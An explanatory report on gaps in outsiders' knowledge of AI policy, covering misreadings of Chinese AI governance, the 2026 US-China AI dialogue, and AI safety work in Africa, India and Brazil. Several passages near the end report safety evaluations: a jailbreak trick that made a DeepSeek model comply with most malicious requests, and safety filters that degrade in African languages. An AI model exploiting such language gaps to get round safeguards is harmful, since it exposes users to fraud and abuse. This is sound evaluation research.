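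One study used an image generator to make pictures of people from 16 countries doing everyday things, then measured how similar they were to a standard picture of a person from the same country. A score near 1 means the activity made little difference to the picture. Scores averaged 0.40 for the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They averaged 0.74 for 13 countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, because the generator kept showing people from those countries in the same stereotyped clothes.

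For India, they also found that the generator depicted members of oppressed castes as poor, and Muslims in religious headgear even in settings where people often take it off. A researcher has to know about India's social divisions to look for these patterns. They did this kind of analysis only for India, out of the 13 countries, although Papua New Guinea had the highest score, at 0.88. Diasporas therefore bring deep knowledge of some countries into the hubs and very little of others. Emigrants are also better at explaining a society than how its telecoms ministry drafts a rule, and their knowledge gradually goes out of date.

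Two of the people who drew attention to the language asymmetry followed Chinese work while based in the hubs. Ng ran Baidu's AI research from California, and Ding worked for GovAI.

Likewise, a missing local affiliation is only weak evidence that authors didn't understand the country they wrote about. *Geodiversity of Research* (2023) compared the countries named in papers about hunger with the places where the authors worked. The share of local authors had fallen for the countries with the most severe hunger, and most researchers who wrote papers without a local author worked in relatively populous and wealthy countries. But some of these outside researchers weren't in safe, wealthy countries, and some papers named a country without really studying it.

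### Other explanations

None of these works isolates the effect of location, because none compares researchers who have the same training and languages but live in different places. At least three other explanations could account for much of the ignorance, and each leads to a different prediction.

One possible cause is researchers' incentives. A researcher in London who influences a British regulator has a result to show her funder, while one who corrects an error about a Brazilian bill may receive only thanks. If incentives matter more than location, a researcher in São Paulo with an American grant will also write mostly about Washington and Brussels rather than Brasília. Some of the neglect may also be deliberate, since a person who cares only about frontier AI could reasonably decide to study only the few countries that develop it.

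Researchers' training may also explain why they know little about other countries. Futerman and colleagues list political science, anthropology and sociology among the disciplines that existential risk research often neglects. If training is what matters, an Indonesia specialist in Oxford should understand Indonesian politics better than a computer scientist in Jakarta. Ding's work fits this explanation, because he needed to read Chinese and know the subject but didn't need to live in China.

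Government secrecy would affect local researchers as well. If a ministry tells nobody why it dropped a draft law, a journalist in the capital may know no more than a reader abroad. One way to check whether secrecy is the cause is to ask a well-informed local who has no government contacts. If she doesn't know either, moving a researcher there probably won't help.

On this evidence, language and training seem the most likely causes of ignorance about China, since it has plenty of researchers to meet and documents to read. For smaller countries, networks and incentives probably matter more, because few people in the hubs know anyone there or gain much from learning about those countries.

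### What moving people or translating documents would fix

| Cause | Moving people | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Helps if they read the language | Fixes most of it, once someone has found the document |
| Personal networks | Fixes much of it | No |
| Travel and visas | Helps, where governments permit it | Only replaces what people would have learned from texts |
| Closed databases | Helps if they move to where access is open | No |
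| Political limits | Little, and may expose them to more risk | Helps with published material only |
| Shared assumptions | Only if the people think differently | A little, if readers take the texts seriously |
| Incentives | Only if the new employer rewards different work | No |
| Lack of training | Slowly, through experience | No |
| Government secrecy | Only if they gain confidential contacts | No |

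The direction of the move also matters. If a London institute hires a researcher from Nairobi, it gains a colleague who knows Kenyan politics, but Kenya loses someone who would have followed the next bill through parliament. Sending a researcher from London to Nairobi for two years avoids this loss, although she will spend much of the first year learning about Kenyan politics.

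## What have outsiders misunderstood about AI in China?

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues argue that misunderstanding, relative to fundamental disagreement, does more to undermine trust between China and the West over AI than people often suppose. They accept that fundamental disagreements will remain, for example over how the individual relates to the state and how closely civilian and military work should mix. But they think people are too quick to blame incompatible values, often without evidence that the values differ in the way assumed.

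They add that even a real disagreement needn't prevent cooperation. People who reject each other's principles can still agree on what to do in a particular case, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an "incompletely theorized agreement". For instance, Buddhist and Western philosophers give the individual very different importance, but both can support the same human rights norms. One critic they cite objects that such shared norms may have too little content to require anything of anyone.

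The paper doesn't measure how much mistrust comes from misunderstanding. It relies on a workshop and published cases, which can show that errors were common but not that they caused the mistrust. To show that, someone would have to correct people's beliefs about China and then check whether they trusted it more. The cases are still worth examining one at a time, because the evidence has changed since 2020 and some of the corrections are better than others.

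### The social credit system

Many people outside China believe that its government gives every citizen a single score for good behaviour. Newspapers and politicians spread the idea. Mike Pence, then the US vice-president, said in 2018 that China planned to have an "Orwellian system" of this kind by 2020.

Scholars cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues describe China's social credit system as a web of separate platforms, with no unified rating of all 1.4 billion people. Financial institutions issue most of the scores, and many of the government's measures target fraud and corruption in local government. Some components, such as blacklists, also exist in the United States.

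The belief had some basis, though. In 2014 China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan to build a national social credit system by 2020. A few cities, including Rongcheng in Shandong province, did score their residents. Rongcheng started each person at 1,000 points and raised or lowered the total based on their conduct. The payments company Ant ran its own commercial score. Someone who took the national plan, the city scores and Ant's product for a single system would arrive at the score described in the headlines.

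China still has no single national social credit score in 2026. The 23 measures on social credit that the central Party and government offices issued in March 2025 deal mainly with credit records, information sharing, and rules for rewarding and punishing conduct. But the punishments can be severe. Courts put people who defy their judgments on a blacklist that stops them from buying plane and high-speed rail tickets. Critics can still object to the blacklists, and their case will be stronger if they don't claim that a single score exists.

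### Privacy law

The second belief is that China barely regulates data privacy. According to Gabbott's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, people usually reason that the state wants to monitor its citizens, so it must let companies collect whatever data they like. American companies have found the belief useful. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told a Senate hearing that some privacy requirements for facial recognition could make American firms fall behind Chinese ones.

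ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues responded by citing enforcement records. China's Ministry of Public Security investigated 683 apps in 2019 and banned 100 of them that November for failing to meet privacy standards. A month later, the industry ministry listed 41 apps that had to change how they handled data. These were a small share of the apps on the Chinese market, so a sceptic in 2020 could reasonably have called the enforcement token.

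That reply is much weaker now that China has a Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in November 2021. The law requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data, gives people the right to see and delete their data, and allows fines of up to 5 percent of a company's annual turnover. In July 2022 the internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, under this law and two others. The United States had no general federal privacy law when Gabbott wrote.

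However, the law restrains companies far more than it restrains the state. Government bodies must follow it, but they needn't tell people how their data is used if doing so would impede official duties. Gabbott points out that China has used AI surveillance against minorities despite official principles that promise respect for privacy. The 2021 law is a reason to worry less about what a Chinese shopping app may legally do with personal data, but not about police surveillance in Xinjiang.

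### Public spending on AI research

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues write that widely reported American figures for China's public investment in AI research "may be inaccurate by an order of magnitude". They cite *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (2019) by Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold, of the Georgetown centre that runs ETO.

A US Air Force general said in 2018 that China had spent about $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. Acharya and Arnold used public Chinese budget and grant data to estimate that the government spent between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion on AI research and development in 2018, including $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion for defence.

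The size of the error depends on which numbers one compares:

- $70 billion is between 8 and 35 times the estimate (70 / 8.4 ≈ 8; 70 / 2.0 = 35).
- $12 billion is between 1.4 and 6 times the estimate (12 / 8.4 ≈ 1.4; 12 / 2.0 = 6).

So "an order of magnitude" is fair for the forecast but too strong for the 2017 figure. The general was also talking about a different quantity, spending on AI systems, which can include private money and purchases of finished products. Acharya and Arnold estimated public spending on research. Part of the supposed error may therefore come from people repeating a figure for one as if it measured the other. Acharya and Arnold called their findings provisional. They had low to moderate confidence in the range, but more confidence that the government wasn't spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research.

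Their estimate is for 2018, and quoting it as current would be another mistake. In 2025 analysts at Bank of America expected China's capital spending on AI to reach as much as $98 billion that year, with around $56 billion of it from government. This figure doesn't contradict the earlier one, because capital spending goes largely on data centres and chips. But someone who learned in 2019 that Chinese state spending on AI was modest should have checked again.

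### Two problems of translation

English readers know the 2030 goal in China's 2017 AI plan as becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center". The Chinese adjective, *zhuyao*, can mean either "main" or "major", and Chinese has no word for "the". Gabbott reports that Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat, wrote that China wants to be "a global innovative center" and not the only one. But Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google's parent company, told a summit in 2017 that the Chinese "will dominate the industries of AI" by 2030, and that their government had said so.

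Fu's reading is grammatically possible, and Schmidt's goes beyond even the stronger translation. But the plan also says that Chinese AI should reach a world-leading level overall by 2030, so it was ambitious on either reading. Both Fu and Schmidt had an interest in how the plan was read. Fu had spent her career representing China abroad, while Schmidt headed a US commission on AI and national security and had a venture capital firm that invested in government contractors.

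The word *anquan* (安全) causes more lasting trouble, because it means both "safety" and "security". In English, AI safety usually suggests preventing accidents and loss of control, while security suggests protection against attackers or threats to the state. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted a resolution with this sentence:

加强网络安全体制建设，建立人工智能安全监管制度。

In one sentence of the resolution, the Party calls for stronger institutions for network *anquan* and a system to supervise AI *anquan*, a word that can mean "safety" or "security". Translators always use "cybersecurity" for the first. The official English version uses "safety" for the second, so a researcher in Berkeley could think that the Party shares her concerns. If the translator had written "AI security", she might have expected censorship and network protection, especially as the sentence comes from the part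 of the resolution on national and public security. The drafters may have intended both meanings.

Regulators' work on *anquan* is more informative than the word itself. A 2024 technical document on *anquan* requirements for generative AI services lists 31 risks, and the first eight concern content that violates "core socialist values", such as material inciting people to overthrow the state. The list also includes discrimination and the leaking of trade secrets, but not loss of control. Yet a governance framework issued later that year by the same standards committee says that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. Its title also uses *anquan*, which the official English version translates as "safety".

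The problem came up again in November 2026, when Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes an English version from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi wants the two countries to "prevent security risks associated with AI". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) uses "safety" in its headline and "security risks" just below. Xi probably said *anquan*, which can mean either, so a search of the English coverage for only one of the two words could miss half of it.

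### Does China ignore AI risk?

Gabbott found that Americans who oppose regulation often wrongly assume that Chinese companies are unregulated. It is more plausible that China regulates political content strictly but does little about the catastrophic risks that concern AI safety researchers. Research, official documents and company practice differ in how far they support this narrower claim.

Concordia AI reported in *State of AI Safety in China* (2025) that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety had more than doubled in a year. Its definition of safety research is much narrower than ETO's and excludes papers about road signs, so they can't explain the growth. Concordia promotes international cooperation on safety and would like the field to look healthy, but anyone can check the papers.

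Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published a risk management framework with Concordia in July 2025. It sets "red lines" for models and covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models against it. Safety teams in London and San Francisco do the same kind of work.

China also has a counterpart to the AI safety institutes, launched in February 2025 around the Paris AI summit. Its English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, but its Chinese name translates as the China AI Development and Safety Research Network. The Chinese name puts development first, and "network" describes the body better because it links existing universities, laboratories and government think tanks. Outsiders may wrongly expect a single institute with its own testing staff, like the British one.

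Government documents now mention severe risks fairly often. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI as a source of risk that officials should monitor. A second version of the governance framework, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, says that the state will improve the monitoring and assessment of AI risks. The amendment is binding, but this provision doesn't specify what a developer of a dangerous model would have to do.

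Company practice is the weakest part of China's AI safety record. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance, a body that Gabbott calls "pseudo-official". They promised, among other things, to have testers try to make their models misbehave. But in September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported on tests that used a common trick for getting round safeguards. A model from DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. The result should be treated with caution because the centre belongs to the department that restricts chip sales to China, but DeepSeek publishes its models, so other laboratories can repeat the test.

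The contrast between countries is less clear when more companies are included. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 safety index gave grades in the D range to all three Chinese developers it assessed, and also to Meta and xAI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did better. On this evidence, it is reasonable to say that China's leading companies do less about extreme risks than the best American ones, and that the government has so far done little to make them do more, but it is wrong to say that Chinese scientists and officials ignore these risks.

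### One dialogue with two names

The two governments agreed to talk about these risks when Xi visited Washington in September 2026, and each published its own account. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives Beijing's text in English.

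| | White House | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

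The two sides' wording on the dialogue is almost identical apart from the name, so they had evidently agreed on the substance. They hadn't agreed on the terminology, or at least Beijing didn't want to announce an agreement. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* notes that China neither confirmed nor denied this. According to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), a Chinese spokesperson said that China attaches importance to the American position and respects the choice of term. Boursorama's *La Chine et les États-Unis conviennent de lancer un dialogue sur l'IA* used warmer language, reporting that Beijing "appréciait" the American term. A French reader could easily have missed that China was politely declining to adopt it.

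The American text calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". AI safety researchers are likely to misread the name, because in their literature "superintelligence" means a system far more capable than humans in almost every field, and no such system exists yet. Beijing's name, "AI Dialogue", is a better guide to what the talks are about.

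The phrase "next exchange" implies an earlier one. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had already held their first AI dialogue during trade talks, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on 24 September. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's UDN, adds that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, chaired it. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* nevertheless called the November talks "inaugural". Starting the dialogue in trade talks put economic officials in charge, which matters to anyone who wants to influence it.

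Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, the incident channel was still mostly an idea. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other. UDN reported that the next round of talks was set for 27 November.

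Before that round, the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement. Bessent also described it in two different ways in one interview, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said at one point that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and at another that no "major military operation" should start without a human. An automatic system that shoots down incoming missiles might break the first rule but comply with the second. Without an agreed text in both languages, each government could believe it was keeping the promise while accusing the other of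 breaking it.

### Errors in other directions

Chinese observers make mistakes too. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues cite Johnston and Shen's (2015) analysis of opinion surveys, which found that Americans and Chinese each held misperceptions about the other nation's character. Chinese observers also tend to treat the United States as the whole West, a habit that came up at the 2019 workshop.

Treating the West as having a single position on AI would be especially misleading in 2026. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A Chinese official who assumed all Western governments agreed would be badly wrong about the European Union, which has binding rules on general-purpose models and wants other countries to adopt similar ones.

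Outsiders can also be too generous to China. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues mention that Western observers have repeatedly failed to predict whether China would become more liberal. Many of those observers were hopeful. Someone who has just learned that the single social credit score is a myth may be tempted to dismiss every other alarming report too. The Beijing AI Principles of 2019, for example, say that AI should respect human privacy, dignity, freedom and rights. This is good evidence of what the scientists who drafted them considered worth saying, but not of what the police do.

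### Telling a misreading from a real conflict

Governments sometimes benefit from calling a conflict a misunderstanding. Gabbott reports that in June 2023 Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, blamed tensions on Washington's "wrong perception" of China and, in the same meeting, demanded that the United States stop suppressing Chinese technology. The Americans probably understood that demand but didn't want to meet it.

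A concern that rests on a misreading should shrink when someone supplies the missing fact. If a person fears China because she thinks it gives every citizen a score, and she relaxes when she learns that it doesn't, the mistake caused her fear. If she objects to the blacklists instead, her mistake had obscured a disagreement. Another test is whether each side would accept the other's description of its position. Fu Ying rejected Schmidt's account of the 2030 goal, which suggests that he misread it, although a government can also disown an aim that has become embarrassing.

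The dispute over global rules is real by this test, because both governments describe it in the same way and a better translation wouldn't remove it. Beijing's spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September that China wants the United Nations to have a central role in AI governance. Wang Yi called in October for "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Trump publicly rejects such rules.

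Actions that bring losses are stronger evidence than speeches. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centres. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. American companies lose sales under these restrictions and Chinese companies lose computing power, and governments don't usually accept such losses because of a mistranslation.

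Outsiders also need to compare China's official promises with what it does. In 2021 China joined the other members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific body, in adopting a recommendation that governments shouldn't use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, but it went on using AI for surveillance. On autonomous weapons, ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues note that China supported a ban on using them on the battlefield but not on developing or producing them. An outsider who reported only that "China supports a ban" would have misread the text, and even a correct reading wouldn't show what the Chinese military was building.

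The September dialogue will soon supply evidence of this kind. If Beijing orders China's AI companies to report serious incidents to a named office, with a deadline and a penalty, it will have given something up to make the channel work. The same goes for Washington, where a voluntary promise from the companies would be weaker evidence than a legal duty. If neither government does this and both keep praising the dialogue, the most likely explanation is that they understand each other but don't want to share the information.

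## What is missed in countries outside the United States, China and Europe?

A wrong claim about AI policy in Kenya or Brazil can last much longer than one about China, because few researchers abroad know enough to object. Foreigners have argued about Chinese AI policy for so long that someone will usually correct a mistake. Often there is no claim about a country to correct, and a researcher who searches for "AI safety" there and finds nothing may conclude that nobody in the country works on it.

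### How much do African governments do about AI safety?

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 26.8 percent of African states showed concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. The figure comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, which looked for evidence in 138 countries. A state counted as active if it had a government framework, a government action, or an initiative by an outside group such as a university or charity. Eleven of the 41 African states in the index qualified, and only Kenya had all three kinds of evidence.

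The standard for evidence was low. Part of Kenya's evidence was a passage in a digital masterplan saying that a future AI plan should ensure that systems are safe and secure. The 26.8 percent figure is also too old to describe the position in 2026, because the index's researchers collected their evidence between November 2021 and November 2023, before South Africa published a policy framework in 2024 and Kenya published an AI strategy in March 2025. Nor does the figure describe work on extreme risks, since Segun and colleagues use "AI safety" broadly enough to include job losses, electronic waste and the online abuse of women.

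Segun and colleagues point out that Africa has computer incident response teams but had no AI safety institute when they wrote. An incident response team takes reports of cyberattacks, warns other organisations and helps with repairs. Its staff may never have tested an AI model, but they already do much of the work of an incident-reporting scheme, so they may be the best people for a foreign researcher to call. Segun and colleagues also count 36 African countries with data protection laws and 39 with laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime, and they see these laws as starting points for AI safety.

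Even counts of national AI strategies are uncertain. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, list 13 African countries that had a strategy or draft policy by July 2025. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, also examine documents from 13 countries, but only nine countries appear on both lists. The two lists together include 17 of Africa's 54 countries, or nearly a third, so Iluobe and Selvan exaggerate when they write that the "overwhelming majority" have no strategy or framework.

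### Kenya

Kenya's AI strategy isn't law. Okolo and Raji describe a 2023 bill, the Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill, which would set up a society to promote the technology and require licences. The proposed AI commissioner that Schwab and colleagues found comes from a later bill, so a researcher who had read only about the 2023 bill would name the wrong future regulator.

Kenya's data protection commissioner and courts have real power over technology companies. Two cases in the High Court in 2025 involved such companies, and neither depended on an AI law. The first concerned Worldcoin, a project that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, which offered Kenyans cryptocurrency in return for scans of their irises. Worldcoin uses the scans to tell people from machines. The government suspended the project in August 2023. The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan group that works on the constitution,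 took it to court, and in May 2025 the High Court ruled that Worldcoin had collected the scans unlawfully and ordered it to delete them. In the other case, the court decided in April 2025 that it could hear a claim against Meta over posts that allegedly fuelled violence in Ethiopia.

Enforcement elsewhere on the continent is uneven. Segun and colleagues say many African states struggle to enforce their data protection laws. But Nigeria's consumer protection commission fined Meta $220 million in 2024 over its handling of users' data. At the time, four AI bills were still before the country's House of Representatives.

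It is unclear whether Kenya has an AI safety institute. Segun and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that no African country had one, although Kenya belonged to the international network of institutes through its special envoy for technology. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) refers to "Kenya's AI Safety Institute" taking part in a joint test in 2025. Adan and Wiaterek also co-wrote the earlier paper. Kenya may have set up an institute in the meantime, or the name may just refer to the team it sends to the network. Before proposing a project that relies on the institute, a researcher should ask who employs its staff.

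In that joint test, which examined AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), the Kenyan team wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili. In an earlier exercise, its role had been to label data. However, Singapore and the United Kingdom led the work, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model itself. They distinguish authority over the design of a test from authority over the computing power, model access and money it needs. In the 12 African evaluation projects they studied, teams that had authority only over design never achieved more than partial independence. So although Kenyan names on a report are good evidence that Kenyans understand the risks, they are weak evidence that Kenyans could repeat the test without outside help.

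Researchers who search only for "safety institutes" could miss many potential partners in Africa. Masakhane is a network of researchers who build language technology for African languages. The ILINA Program in Nairobi trains Africans to work on AI governance and catastrophic risks, so Sundaram and Mani's claim that no African institution explicitly focuses on such risks is doubtful. Research ICT Africa in Cape Town studies digital policy more generally. A researcher who wanted to test whether a model helps fraudsters in Kiswahili might need help from all three kinds of organisation and from someone who understands mobile money.

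### Why a government might reject a safety proposal

Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from ten African governments and the African Union, issued between 2023 and 2026. They also read the African Union's strategy and national documents from 13 countries (their introduction says 12). They rated each source by hand for tone and for emphasis on development and safety, and rated how detailed the strategies were. They decided against automated text analysis because they thought the collection was too small and varied.

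Every strategy scored "high" for its emphasis on development. On safety, the national documents divided almost evenly:

- high: Nigeria and Morocco
- medium to high: Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda
- medium: South Africa
- low: Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania

Ethiopia scored medium to high for its strategy but low for its speeches, so a strategy alone may not reflect a government's priorities. Iluobe and Selvan quote its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as saying "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI". When governments did discuss risk, they mostly talked about disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found almost nothing about longer-term risks such as the concentration of power or the loss of human oversight.

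These ratings are useful but fairly rough. Iluobe and Selvan don't report whether a second reader would have given the same scores, and they left out some speeches and statements because of language problems. The boundary between near-term and long-term risk is also debatable. For example, Iluobe and Selvan note that Kenya's strategy discusses "data colonialism" and the power of technology platforms, which sounds a lot like the concentration of power they say governments ignore. Public statements also show how a government wants to appear, so they reveal little about what officials worry about in private.

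Still, the findings suggest why a sensible proposal might fail. A government that can't supply reliable electricity may see AI safety as something to pay for later. Officials can also act on deepfakes and fraud, because these have identifiable victims and fit existing laws, whereas it's unclear which ministry should handle loss of control. Iluobe and Selvan don't think this fully excuses the neglect, partly because some of the harms are already happening and large technology companies influence what governments prioritize.

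Distrust of foreign powers is another likely reason. Segun and colleagues write that Africa's history gives it every reason to protect its control over technology. They mention a 2020 report that hackers, suspected to be Chinese, had taken camera footage from the African Union's headquarters. Beijing denied this. They also worry about dependence on American companies. A government with these concerns might refuse to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, however well someone explains the catastrophic risks. It might be much more willing to join a project that tests models for mobile-money fraud.

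### India

India has no general AI law. In November 2025 its electronics ministry published voluntary AI governance guidelines that rely mainly on existing laws. The guidelines propose a group of senior officials to coordinate policy, with support from an expert committee and an AI safety institute, and leave enforcement to existing regulators such as the central bank.

The binding rules are in less obvious places. In February 2026 the ministry amended its rules for online platforms, which must now label AI-generated images, audio and video, and remove some unlawful content within three hours of an official order. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a law is in force when it isn't. Parliament passed a data protection act in 2023, but most of companies' duties under it begin more than three years later, because the government didn't publish the detailed rules until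 November 2025 and then delayed most duties by another 18 months.

A ministry can also put pressure on companies, and then withdraw it, without any change in the law. On 1 March 2024 the ministry advised platforms to get government permission before offering unreliable or under-tested AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors objected, and two weeks later the ministry dropped the requirement in a new advisory, but companies had learned that it was willing to make such a demand.

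ETO ranks India fifth in its broad count of AI safety articles, but some of the most relevant Indian work isn't labelled AI safety. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes three academic audits of commercial systems that recognise faces or speech. In all three, systems that performed well on Western tests did much worse on Indian faces and voices. LibTech India analysed tens of millions of wage payments to rural workers and broke down delays and rejections by caste. The payment system relies on a digital identity scheme rather than advanced AI, but the researchers know how to find out which people an automated system fails, and an American test of bias probably wouldn't include caste.

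Outsiders can't always get this kind of evidence. Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system in the state of Telangana that matches people's records across databases, but couldn't get access. It published its method and human rights findings instead. Galdon Clavell and Magaard take the lack of access as a sign of little accountability, though it doesn't show how accurate the system was.

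### Brazil

Brazil's Senate passed the country's main AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, in December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies had not voted on it by the end of 2025, and readers can check the chamber's own record for any later vote. If deputies change the text, it returns to the Senate. The Senate's version would ban some uses of AI, regulate high-risk uses more strictly, and have the data protection authority, ANPD, coordinate other regulators.

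A foreign survey that listed Brazil as "bill pending" would be accurate but would miss restrictions that Brazilian authorities imposed without the bill. In February 2024, the electoral court banned deepfakes in election campaigns. In July, the data protection authority (ANPD) used existing law to stop Meta from training AI on Brazilians' posts, with a fine of 50,000 reais for each day of disobedience. It lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to tell users about the practice and make it easier to object.

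Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, with less than half of one percent for oversight and governance. That share is at most about $21 million. It doesn't include everything regulators and courts spend, but it gives some idea of how few people the plan will pay to examine AI systems.

One system that has been audited is Robot Laura, which warns hospital staff when a patient may be getting worse. By 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits. Galdon Clavell's organisation, Eticas, audited it for the Inter-American Development Bank using 2,874 patient records. Among patients aged 18 to 39 whom the system flagged, the prediction was right for 67.9 percent of men but only 39.3 percent of women. It was also more likely to miss danger in younger women. The exact percentages may be unreliable because the records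 came from a single hospital, where young patients rarely die. But a hospital could act on the audit's finding immediately, and no test of a general-purpose model would have revealed it.

Local researchers may also work under names that a foreigner wouldn't think to search for. O Panóptico, for example, is a project in Rio de Janeiro that monitors how police use facial recognition. It publishes mainly in Portuguese, and its name contains neither "AI" nor "safety".

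### When a safety test meets another language

Companies use safety filters to check whether a chatbot's conversation breaks a set of rules, and researchers use them as automatic judges in safety tests. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested how well these filters work in ten African languages. They started with questions written to provoke harmful answers by experts in six African countries, including health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. For each situation, they then used language models to write a set of rules, a conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them.

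Each filter's score is its F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that break a rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking conversations that the filter flags. F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), shown here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Filter | All in English | Conversation in an African language, rules in English | Both in an African language |
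|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |

The larger gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model, fell from 95.1 to 52.0. If half of the conversations broke a rule, as the design implies, it would have done better by flagging every conversation, which would give a precision of 50 percent, a recall of 100 percent and a score of about 67. The model did much better when the rules stayed in English, so its main difficulty may have been understanding the rules. Of the 15 models that Abdullahi and colleagues tested, 14 scored lower with everything in an African language than with everything in English.

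Poor translation may explain part of the drop. Abdullahi and colleagues used Google Translate and removed low-scoring translations, but native speakers checked samples in only four of the languages. The English test set also wasn't identical to the others. The test isn't entirely local either, because the questions came from African experts but GPT-5 wrote the rules.

Testers can also mistake a model's incompetence for caution. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found that models often failed to help with harmful requests in African languages because their replies were garbled or incomplete. A test that checks only whether the model helped would count these replies as refusals. The same model might become dangerous once its Hausa improved, and nobody would have noticed that it had never learned to refuse.

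Leading models now do much better than this. In AfriGuard, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 98.8 out of 100 for handling risk in English and 96.7 in African languages, while Meta's older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B fell from 76.0 to 32.2. Another OpenAI model did the scoring, which might have favoured Luna, although people checked a sample. The prompts were ordinary requests, and tricks to get round the safeguards might work better. Still, as of late 2026, not all frontier models are unsafe in African languages. The danger is greater with the cheaper and older models that many organisations can afford.

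Azime and colleagues also used their data to train a small filter that performed about as well as much larger filters. Their group includes members of Masakhane and researchers at universities in Nigeria, Ethiopia, Senegal and South Africa. A foreign team that overlooked them would miss the test data, the filter, and the people who could explain why a test had gone wrong.

### Do these countries matter for catastrophic risk?

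Some researchers would accept all of this and still spend nearly all their time on the United States and China. If the danger is a system that escapes human control or lets a small group seize power, the people best placed to prevent it work at the leading developers or in the governments that can inspect those companies. Iluobe and Selvan cite an estimate that Africa accounts for less than 0.5 percent of the world's production of machine learning and large language models. A researcher with one year to study whether anyone can stop a dangerous training run will probably learn more in Washington or Beijing than in Nairobi.

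Iluobe and Selvan conclude instead that African governments should join the international talks before others settle the rules, because those governments can't control these risks alone. Knowledge of such countries could matter for catastrophic risk in at least four ways, some more convincing than others.

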